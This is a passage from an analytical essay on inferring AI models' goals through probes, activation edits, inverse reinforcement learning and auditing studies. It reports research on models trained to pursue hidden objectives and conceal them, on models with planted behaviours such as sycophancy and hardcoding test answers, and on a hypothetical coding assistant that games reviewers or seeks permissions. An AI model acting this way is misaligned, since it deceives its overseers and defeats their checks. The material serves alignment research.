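Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues measured the gap for several concepts in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Their network had the same design as the one Bush and colleagues used. For each concept, they trained a probe, altered the network's activity until the probe gave a different answer, and counted how often the network's action changed to match. They scored the probe's predictions with F1, which combines the share of true cases the probe finds with the share of its positive answers that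 are right.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (out of 100) | Edits that changed the action as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the player will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

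The player's direction and the next box are fairly easy to decode, but editing them hardly changes anything. Editing the next target, the closest of the four to the ordinary idea of a goal, has the weakest effect.

Editing a representation can have a weak effect because the model doesn't use it, or because the investigator has found a poor way to edit it. It would therefore be premature to conclude that the network makes no use of its record of the player's route. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later traced the plans to particular *channels*, which are grids of activity with one value for each square of the board. Editing the player's channels directly changed the action as intended 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for the earlier probe. Even the higher figure may be too low, because these channels matter only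 when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

The result also depends on the test. Bush and colleagues had edited the same kind of representation in levels with a short route and a long one, altering the network's activity to favour the long route. The network took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases when they edited the player's path, and in 56 to 81 per cent when they edited a box's path, depending on the layer. Edits in random directions succeeded at most about a third of the time. But Bush and colleagues used simple levels and repeated parts of the edit at every step, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult levels and edited one square at a time. Depending on which study they had read, someone who knew only one could have been confident that the network uses its plan for the player's movements or that it doesn't.

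Wiping the channels gave clearer evidence that the network uses them. When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped what 59 plan-carrying channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels that the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because wiping a random 37 of the plan-carrying ones still cut it by 41.3 per cent.

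Probes can miss information that affects a model's output and find information that doesn't. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both results in vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the activity at an object's position changed the model's count, although probes could recover little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count easily, but swapping the activity had no effect.

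The best-known attempt to edit a goal used a network that looks for cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined 128 channels about halfway through the network by eye and found that 11 of them tracked where the cheese was. When they set one of the layer's 32,768 values, in one of those 11 channels, to a high number, the network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze instead of the real cheese.

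They also replaced the activity in all 11 channels with activity from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at a key junction in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not only, through the position of the cheese.

Editing the channels only partly redirected the network. Mini and colleagues scored how readily the network would go straight to each square, using the average probability it gave to the moves along the way. On one size of maze, editing one channel gave 0.647 and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also track cheese in ways they had not found.

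Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels a representation of the network's goal. The edits also fit a more modest description, in which the channels record where the cheese is and another part of the network makes it go there. Changing the record would then be like moving a shop's pin on a driver's map, which sends the driver to the wrong street without changing which shop they want. Another of their experiments points towards this description. They subtracted the difference that the presence of cheese makes to the network's activity, and the network largely stopped going for the cheese. They report that this often has the same effect as the network not perceiving cheese there at all. Adding the difference a second time did not make the network seek cheese any more. To show that a representation sets the goal, an investigator would need an edit that changes what the network looks for without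 changing its record of where things are.

For the language model, editing mostly failed. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of grids that differed in the position of the player or the goal, and therefore in the best move, and copied activity from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's action in 456 attempts. Copying every layer always did, but that is equivalent to replacing the grid or, if done just before the model answers, replacing the answer. The model may still use the decoded map, since the information may be spread over many layers, but these results don't prove that it does. Arghal and colleagues call the causal link an open challenge.

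An AI could run every edit in these studies, including the search for the right strength, but someone has to decide when the network's action counts as following the edit. In the Sokoban table, the network seldom made a push that would obviously strand a box, however strong the edit. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore added the best-case measure, which counts an edit as successful if it could produce any of the alternative moves without stranding the box. This sensible choice raises the success rate for boxes from 49 to 82.5 per cent.

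### Repeating the tests in new settings

The maze network trained only on mazes with the cheese in the top-right part. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Using three distances, including how far the cheese is from the junction, they predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always predicting that it would is 71.4 per cent accurate.

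The 11 channels track the cheese wherever it is, but their influence on the network varies. When Mini and colleagues copied in activity from a maze with cheese near the old training area, the network went where the channels indicated. When the copied activity placed the cheese far from that area, it had no effect on where the network went. An investigator who had edited the channels only in familiar mazes would have had good evidence that the network pursues cheese, but would have made bad predictions about its behavior in unfamiliar mazes.

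The Sokoban network's plans hold up better when the levels get larger. Its original output stage could only handle boards of one size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with probes that read the next move from the network's activity. They didn't retrain the rest of the network, and it solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions than any it had trained on. In the later study, they made the connections that extend a plan from square to square 1.4 times as strong, and the network solved a 40-by-40-square level.

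This is good evidence that the plans keep their role on larger boards. It is weaker evidence about the goal, because the network's task in all these levels was to put boxes on targets. A test that Arghal and colleagues ran on the language model has the same limitation. They rotated, reflected and transposed their grids and swapped the start with the goal, and found no significant change in performance. So the model wasn't relying on a quirk of the layout, but in every grid it was still prompted to go to a square marked as the goal.

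A new setting tests a claim about a goal only if it separates things that used to occur together, as moving the cheese separated it from the corner. An AI can generate thousands of variations on a task, but most will keep those things together, as rotating the grid does, and someone has to judge which variations matter. For the coding assistant, changing the programming language may be much less informative than replacing a careful reviewer with a careless one.

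### Separating the prompt's goal from the model's own

Arghal and colleagues' model and the coding model with the list of sub-tasks both got their goals from their prompts. To find a goal that didn't come from the prompt, an investigator needs to study behaviour that the model wasn't instructed to produce.

In another of their experiments, they added a key and a locked door to the grids. When the door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. A third set of grids had two equally short paths to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached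 the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent in matching grids without a key.

Some of these numbers need a baseline. Two of the four directions usually lead towards any given square, so a fair number of wrong moves would go towards the key's square even if it were empty. The 67.3 per cent should be compared with how often the model takes the same path when no key lies on it, which may not be half the time. Success drops by about four runs in a hundred, which could easily be due to chance. The model probably is drawn to the key, but perhaps less strongly than the headline figures suggest.

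The model's pull towards the key could have three explanations. Getting the key may be one of the model's goals. The key may instead be a distraction, which is how Arghal and colleagues describe the behaviour on their poster. Or the model may have learned that keys usually matter, as they do in most games. In their paper, Arghal and colleagues lean towards this last explanation, conjecturing that associations from training compete with the goal in the prompt.

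The prompt complicates all three readings. For the grids with keys, it included the rules that a key can unlock doors and that the player must pick up the key before opening a door, along with an example grid containing a key and a door. A model that applied those rules carelessly might fetch a key when there was no door, even without any influence from games it had read about in training. On the grids with two equally short paths, taking the key also adds no steps, so even a model whose only goal was to reach the goal square might take it in case it proved useful.

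Since nobody planted this behaviour, there is no known answer to check against, but further experiments could separate the readings. One would be to delete the rules about keys from the prompt. If the pull disappeared, the prompt had created it, or at least had been needed to bring it out. If it survived, four more changes would help:

| Change to the experiment | If the model is distracted | If it has learned that keys usually matter | If it wants keys |
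|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the key with a meaningless symbol | The pull remains | The pull disappears | The pull disappears |
| State that there is no door and the key does nothing | The pull probably remains | The pull weakens | The pull remains |
| Put walls around the key so that reaching it takes a planned detour | The model starts towards it and gives up | Detours are rare, especially long ones | The model makes the detour |
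| Add a second key | Both keys attract it | One key is enough | It collects both |

These predictions are rough, and a mixed result is quite likely. The existing figures are some evidence against a strong desire for keys, since the model usually left the key alone on the grids without a door. But they don't distinguish distraction from a learned expectation.

An investigator could train a probe to detect whether the model represents a locked door, then apply it to grids that have none. If the probe detected a door mainly in the runs where the model went for the key, the model would seem to be acting on a false belief that there is a door. The investigator could then try to remove that belief and see whether the model stopped going for the key. The failed single-layer edits suggest that removing it would take some work.

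An AI could carry out all of these experiments from a one-page specification, and might well have proposed most of them. It is harder to specify in advance when to stop. Someone has to decide that the prompt's rules about keys are a serious rival explanation and that, for example, the letter marking the key on the grid isn't. If the pull survived every change in the table, someone would also have to decide whether such a persistent habit differs from a desire, and their answer would depend on the account of goals they started with.

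## Choosing between goals that fit the same findings

Three explanations of the language model's pull towards the key were consistent with the results of every experiment that Arghal and colleagues ran. Investigators will often find that the evidence fits several incompatible conclusions equally well, a problem philosophers call *underdetermination*. Researchers have worked out fairly precisely how severe this problem is for evidence about behaviour, and their results also show what evidence from inside a model would have to add.

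### Inferring rewards from actions

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of working out an agent's goals from its behavior. The usual formulation uses a *reward function* R, which assigns a number to each state of the world or to each action in a state, and the agent's policy π, which here gives a single action π(s) for each state s. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer R from π, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with R and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

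Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They assumed that the agent behaves optimally and, in the simplest case, that the investigator knows its whole policy and the effects of every action. Let V(s) be the total reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less. If rewards depend only on the state, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every state s and every alternative action a,

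Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sums run over possible next states s′. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this from the definition of an optimal policy. It means that the agent's own action always leads to a future at least as good as any alternative would.

Many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because it makes both sides zero and any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule to prefer the reward function under which the observed policy beats other policies by the most. This produces an answer, but the rule comes from the investigator, not the data. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

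### One policy, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. They split an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and bias. A pair (p, R) explains the agent if p(R) = π, where π is the agent's policy. They assume the investigator already knows the environment and the complete policy, so watching the agent for longer would give no new information.

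Suppose the coding assistant works with two reviewers. One accepts only short fixes and the other accepts only long ones, and the assistant gives each reviewer the kind they accept. Let R be 1 for a fix that its reviewer will accept and 0 otherwise.

| Option | R | −R | No reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer, short fix (chosen) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| First reviewer, long fix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second reviewer, short fix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
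| Second reviewer, long fix (chosen) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The assistant's choices fit a planner that maximizes R, a planner that minimizes −R, and a planner that returns "short for the first reviewer, long for the second" whatever reward function it receives. So the assistant may be seeking acceptance, it may dislike acceptance but always choose what it dislikes most, or it may have a fixed habit and no goal. Armstrong and Mindermann use a planner like the third to prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy.

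Simplicity can't tell us which of the three explanations above is right. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running a planner on its reward function yields the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. But anyone who has the policy can build each of the three explanations with a few extra lines of code, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Simplicity can't determine the sign of the reward either, since negating both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs.

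These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short, and a contrived language could reverse them. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the split that captures a person's actual biases is much more complex than these degenerate ones. They argue for this only qualitatively. People's judgements about what is irrational vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions, so any particular split seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour. They conclude that an investigator needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these.

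### Assuming the wrong kind of agent

Most practical methods assume a planner. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong that assumption can be before the inference fails. They count an inference as successful if the inferred reward function has exactly the same optimal policies as the true one.

If the investigator assumes that the agent is optimal, the inference allows for no mistakes by the agent. A second common assumption, *Boltzmann rationality*, is that the agent takes an action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Q is the reward the agent can expect if it takes the action and behaves optimally afterwards, and β sets how reliably it prefers better actions. This assumption allows for many mistakes. The inference still succeeds if the agent follows a very different rule, provided it takes every action sometimes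 and the best actions most often. The inference can fail if the agent's most frequent choice in some state is a mistake.

Under every standard assumption, a mistake about how much the agent discounts later rewards, or about what its actions do, can make the inferred reward wrong. Even with the right assumptions, Skalse and Abate cannot guarantee that the inferred reward will lead to the right policies once the effects of actions change. But their standard requires an exact match. They presume that small mistakes would lead to similar policies, and leave that case for later work.

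In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about an agent in new conditions. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility using an internal model of the world, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are accurate in the conditions where the observer has watched it. The observer also sees the utility each decision produced.

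Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, whose results depend partly on the patient's blood pressure. They construct two internal models that agree with all the observed data, then suppose that every patient takes another drug, which fixes blood pressure at one level. Under the first model, treatment 1 then works for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. Under the second, treatment 1 works for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. The observer can't tell which treatment the AI would choose, even though its goal is known and is the same in both cases. The models differ only about patients whose blood pressure would naturally be at a different level, and nobody has seen how those patients respond when the drug changes it.

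Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when behaviour is enough to rule out a choice. In this example, the observer can rule out treatment 0 only if the proportion of patients on treatment 1 who had the relevant blood pressure and a good result, plus the proportion of patients on treatment 0 who had that blood pressure and a bad result, is more than 1. The total is 0.6, so the observer can't rule it out. Only 40 per cent of patients naturally have that blood pressure, so neither proportion could exceed 0.4, and the total could not have exceeded 0.8 whatever the results.

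If the observer knows that some part of the environment will change but not how, the agent's behaviour rules out nothing. The same is true if the observer measures one utility, such as correctness, but the agent pursues a proxy for it, such as approval, unless the observer assumes some link between the two. If that link is strong enough, the observer can still learn something about what the agent will do, though less than by measuring the agent's real goal.

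### Whether looking inside breaks the tie

In all these results, the observer sees only behaviour and its consequences. Bellot and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty to not knowing the agent's internal mechanisms, which interpretability researchers study.

Suppose the team finds that the assistant drafts several fixes, one part of the network scores each draft, and another part picks the draft with the highest score. The team could raise a poor draft's score and see whether the assistant picks it. If the assistant were following a fixed habit, there would be no score to raise. In effect, the team would have separate access to the reward and the planner, which they couldn't get from behaviour alone, however much of it they observed.

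If the assistant gives a faulty fix the highest number, they could also check whether another part of the network represents the fault. If it does, and the scoring part has access to that information, it would be hard to argue that the assistant wants correct code and missed the fault.

This is a good argument, but it depends on finding two separable parts, and a network may have learned its responses without ever scoring alternatives. Even when the parts exist, the team has to work out what the score measures. If it rises with both approval and correctness, it fits either goal, just as the model's choices did.

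The sign also remains arbitrary, because the team could describe the same computation equally well by multiplying every number by −1 and saying that the selecting part takes the lowest.

It may not even be clear which parts of a network produce its behavior. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network might do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Or it might check whether only the first is true or only the second is. Because the network was small, they could search its circuits exhaustively. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and on average about 536 ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates.

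Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might implement them. To pass, an algorithm had to predict the network's output correctly whenever the researchers swapped in internal states from other inputs. Both algorithms passed, with 159 perfect matches in total. As hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000.

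In some ways, supporting a claim about a model's goals is less difficult than these numbers suggest. A circuit can compute XOR on its own without the full network relying on it, and a stricter test would also measure the effect of the parts left out. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations for networks trained on several tasks at once, at least up to four tasks, and language models learn many more. Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that algorithms can stay fairly stable while the components that carry them out change. Still, the swapping test is demanding by the field's standards, and it did not select a single algorithm. Preferring the smallest circuit did not help either. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large models may be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

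A model may also use different mechanisms for different versions of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found with different variants of the same task can overlap little and work poorly on each other's examples. The team might therefore correctly describe how the assistant chooses fixes for one kind of bug but be wrong about another kind.

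### Relabelling and real disagreement

Some of these ambiguities don't matter for safety. Méloux and colleagues did not count interpretations that differed only by swapping 0 and 1, and the two signs of the assistant's score shouldn't count as different interpretations either. "Takes the highest R" and "takes the lowest −R" predict the same choices in every situation and the same response to every edit of the network. The sign matters to Armstrong and Mindermann because they want machines to serve people's preferences, and a machine that served −R would do the opposite of what the person wanted. A company that only wants to predict its assistant can pick either sign, and can also double every reward or add a constant to all of them.

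The fixed habit and the goal of acceptance are competing explanations because they could predict different behavior in situations the team hasn't seen. For example, a third reviewer might accept only fixes with comments. An assistant that seeks acceptance would start writing comments, while one with the old habit would have no reason to.

Attributing an agent's failure to its planner or to its reward can lead to different predictions. Suppose a coding assistant's code seldom handles unusual inputs correctly. Its goal may be correct code, but it is bad at thinking of such inputs. Or its goal may be code that looks finished, which it is good at producing. Its present behaviour is the same either way, but a more capable successor with the same goal would fix the problem in the first case and might hide it better in the second.

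Approval and permissions are especially awkward to choose between because they can be equivalent goals in one environment but not in another. Suppose that each approval brings new permissions with probability q, and that the model can't get them any other way. A reward of 1 for each approval then has the same expected value as a reward of 1/q for each grant of permissions. Skalse and Abate prove that moving reward between an action's possible results in this way doesn't change how policies rank, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. All policies therefore rank the same under both goals while q stays fixed, but not if the company stops granting permissions after approval.

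Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their own results, which is that several explanations are acceptable if each is good enough for prediction and control. This works for XOR, where the network has four possible inputs and every explanation predicts the correct output for all of them. It is less reassuring for a language model, because nobody can test every input and the rival explanations may disagree about the untested ones.

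### A thousand tests of the coding assistant

The company now gives the assistant 1,000 tests. In each, it can write one of two fixes, and the reviewers will approve only one. In 980 tests, the approved fix is correct. In the other 20, it has a fault that the reviewers miss, and the correct fix looks wrong to them. The assistant writes the approved fix every time, and approval always brings wider permissions.

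| Goal | Choices it predicts when the approved fix is correct (980 tests) | Choices it predicts when the approved fix is faulty (20 tests) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Correct code | 980 | 0 | 980 |
| Permissions | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

The hypothesis that the assistant wants correct code is right in 98 per cent of tests. All the evidence against it comes from the remaining 20 tests. An auditor who checked 50 tests at random would have about a 35 per cent chance of seeing none of those 20.

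How strongly those 20 tests count against correctness depends on what mistakes the assistant makes. It made none in the other 980, so its ordinary error rate is probably below about 1 in 300. If mistakes were equally likely in every test, an assistant that wanted correct code would almost never get all 20 wrong. But in each of these 20 tests, the fault was subtle enough to fool the reviewers. If the assistant learned to program from similar people, it may miss the same faults. If each fault had a 90 per cent chance of fooling it, an assistant that wanted correct code would choose the faulty fix in all 20 tests with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The results would then be only about eight times as likely from an assistant that wanted approval as from one that wanted correct code.

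The team could try to settle this by looking inside the model for signs that it represents the faults. They could also write tests with faults that the assistant has shown it can find but a careless reviewer would miss.

No test in the set separates approval from permissions, and adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. The team needs a test in which the assistant can get only one of the two. For example, they could offer two equally correct fixes, one that the reviewer will approve without granting any permissions, and one that the reviewer will reject but that triggers an automatic grant. An assistant that wants approval should write the first, and one that wants permissions should write the second. The assistant also has to believe that the grant will happen, so a probe for that belief would be useful. Without that belief, it may choose the first fix even though it wants permissions,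 and the team will wrongly conclude that it wants approval.

An AI could do most of this work. If two goals are written down precisely enough, it can search for situations where the best action for one is not the best for the other, and it can search far more situations than a person could. A person can check any situation it proposes as a test by working out which action best serves each goal there, without repeating the search.

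However, the search starts from a list of goals, and that list may be incomplete. The assistant might instead want to avoid being replaced, or to write fixes like those that earned approval in training. Either goal could predict all 1,000 choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that there will always be more candidates, so someone must decide which to test. They can base that decision partly on how the developers trained the assistant and how much harm a mistake could do. The permissions hypothesis is worth testing even if it is unlikely, because the company is about to give the assistant access to its production systems.

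An AI may well suggest rival goals that the team would have missed. It is harder to know when its list is good enough, because the 1,000 results contain no sign of a missing goal. A list made by people has the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human judges as much as to machines, and that people agree about each other's motives only because they share assumptions that they did not get from observation. An AI trained on human writing may have picked up many of these assumptions. They may not suit a language model, since neither people nor the AI learned them from one, and the theorem gives no reason to expect people to judge this better than the AI.

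## Scoring AI investigators against known answers

Whether an AI judges mechanistic evidence about a model's goals as well as people do is partly an empirical question. A direct test would need models whose goals are already known, and under the premise about ground truth there are none. Researchers have instead compared an AI's explanations with ones that human experts published, and have planted behaviours in models to check whether an AI finds them.

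### Published explanations as the answer key

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a large language model, to work out what each component of a circuit does, which usually takes several researchers a long time. They gave it the components of a circuit that earlier researchers had found. The agent could see which tokens an attention head draws on, read off the words that a layer favours, and patch activity from one prompt into another. In each round it studied the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose its next experiments. It made about 14 tool calls per component, and a last step grouped the components with similar functions.

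Haklay and colleagues used six published circuit analyses as an answer key. Two of them concern sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should finish with "Mary". Another language model, GPT-5, acted as judge and matched each of the agent's descriptions to the expert description that fitted it best.

Haklay and colleagues call the agent's results competitive with the experts', although the agent didn't consistently match the experts. A simpler system that wrote its descriptions in one pass from a fixed batch of experimental results did about as well. The scoring was also fairly lenient. The published analyses sort components into two to seven groups, so a vague description can pass if it is closer to the right group's description than to the others. For the circuit with two groups, a judge that chose at random would be right about half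 the time.

The answer key contained mistakes, and an agent that noticed them would lose marks. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head a "previous-token" head, meaning one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this label, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token got the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. In a circuit that tracks which object is in which box, they also found heads that didn't always match their published labels.

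An AI investigator may also remember the published answer instead of working it out. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences, without letting it run any experiments, it listed the individual heads and the published function of each. Its earlier work hadn't made this obvious, because it had never mentioned recognising the task, had mostly used different terms from the published ones, and had got some heads wrong. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering this circuit, so the judge may have known the answers too. For the circuit that tracks objects in boxes, Claude didn't claim to know the published account but guessed something close to it.

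To find out how much Claude relied on the experiments, the researchers mixed random noise into the results it received. Its accuracy fell substantially once noise made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, so it can't have been working from memory alone. With less noise, its accuracy hardly changed. Claude may have seen the pattern through the noise or filled in the gaps from memory, and the experiment can't show which.

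An AI investigator could give a plausible answer about goals in the same way. People have written a great deal about AI systems that seek approval, so the investigator might report that the coding assistant seeks approval before examining any evidence. Even if the report were right, it would add nothing to what the company could have guessed.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert labels. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should make little difference to the model. Each head has one part that determines which tokens it attends to (KQ) and another that determines what information it passes on (OV). Haklay and colleagues swapped these parts separately between heads h₁ and h₂ and defined the distance between the heads as

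dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much a swap changes the model's next-token predictions. They then scored each grouping of heads between −1 and 1, with a high score if heads are closer to their own group than to the next nearest.

On the five tasks tested, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. In four of the five, groupings that did better on the swap test also tended to agree better with the experts'. The test is therefore informative, and it can help someone choose between several runs of the same agent. But it scores only the grouping, so an agent could group every head correctly, describe every group wrongly, and still get full marks.

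Published circuit analyses describe what components respond to, what they affect and sometimes how the model uses them, so even a flawless answer key built from such analyses would not include the model's goals.

### The auditing game

Researchers can choose the answer by planting a flaw in a model. In an *auditing game*, one team trains the flaw into the model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

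In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model something closer to a goal than most later work has. They first trained it on documents they wrote about 52 invented errors made by *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training in imitation of human raters. One such error was giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and not to reveal why.

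A model that exploits those 47 errors may have learned 47 separate habits. Marks and colleagues therefore tested it on the remaining five errors, and on new ones described in news articles in its prompt. It exploited both kinds much more than it had before this training. They say a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective in a wide variety of settings, including ones it didn't encounter in training. By this definition, the model's objective is to do whatever it believes reward models score highly.

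A follower of Dennett could accept this as ground truth. The representational account would also require finding an internal state that plays the right role, which Marks and colleagues don't require. Even on their own definition, knowing how they had trained the model gave them only part of the answer. They point out that developers can train a model to show particular behaviours but have little control over which objective it learns. They had to infer the objective from its behaviour in new situations, much as they would have with a model nobody had tampered with.

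Four teams of people then investigated the model. Three had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. The successful teams all found the small set of training documents that described the errors. The fastest used features from a sparse autoencoder to find them, but Marks and colleagues say a simpler search for similar text would have worked too.

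The teams found documents that more or less stated the answer. This is a good way for a developer to investigate its own model, but it doesn't involve inferring goals from circuits. If small influences scattered across its training taught the coding assistant to seek permissions, there would be no such documents to find.

People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI can start afresh each time. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported testing an investigator agent on the same game. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single investigator solved the game 13 per cent of the time under what Anthropic considers realistic conditions. Its weaknesses included fixating on early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings,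 the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

Pooling is a sensible remedy for fixation, since the agent is likely to fixate on different things in different runs. If each run independently had a 13 per cent chance of success, a pool of ten would contain at least one correct answer about 75 per cent of the time, but it would also contain many wrong ones, and whoever combines the findings would have to recognise the right one. Anthropic also warns that it used this game to both develop and test the agent, so the agent may do worse on other games.

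### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives investigators many more targets, with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. Some versions flatter every user. Others favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, or hardcode the expected answers to impossible programming problems and present the result as a real solution. For each behaviour, the researchers trained some versions on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They also trained every version not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

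The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could write 25,000 tokens before it had to submit up to ten guesses. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, counted the run as a success if any guess strongly implied the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

All the investigators could chat with the model, and most had one extra tool. A *black-box tool* uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a *white-box tool* reads or changes its internal activity.

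| What the investigator had | Type of tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write many user messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper that writes the start of many of the model's replies | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Conversations recorded by Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
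| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper was a second AI that wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. When the investigator had the same three techniques but had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with chat alone.

Much of the best tool's lead depends on how the researchers planted the behaviours. The tool relies on continuing raw text, which suits models that learned their behaviour from documents, and it succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on those models. It helped much less on models that had learned from demonstrations, and hardly at all under the stricter training against confessing.

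White-box tools gave small and uneven gains. On the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, the five tools raised investigators' average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on the corresponding models that had learned from demonstrations. On models with the stricter training, investigators did nearly four points worse with the tools than with chat alone.

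Results in individual cases can look much better. Some of the models express scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. In the version that learned this from documents and had the milder training, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight using a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features related to regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator then asked about AI policy. With two of the black-box tools, however, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

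Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an investigator may see good evidence and still fail to identify the behavior. On the models that hardcode answers, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for hardcoding. On models that become more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, the Petri summaries described this behavior, but the investigators called it sycophancy.

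Sometimes a tool misled the investigators. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to misbehaviour it hadn't engaged in, and the investigators spent their time looking into the false confession.

In the hardcoding and enthusiasm cases, the investigator misinterpreted sound measurements. This was a small-scale version of the interpretive step, since the investigator only had to reach a claim about behaviour rather than goals. The weakness may not be permanent. Haiku 4.5 was not the strongest model available at the time, and Sheshadri and colleagues think some of the gap may close as agents improve.

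### Planted rules and predicted decisions

Any tool can look good when tested on a model that will explain itself if asked the right way. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues control for this by deciding in advance what each model will say about itself. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model follows a randomly chosen rule that uses one to four of them. Some models learned to state their true rule, some to state a false one, and some had no training in explaining themselves.

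One AI saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and wrote down its guess at the rule behind them. A second AI used that guess to predict the model's decisions on new cases. The score was the percentage of correct predictions, so no judge had to compare two descriptions.

| What the AI received | Model has no training in explaining | Model states its true rule | Model states a false rule |
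|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten decisions and the model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
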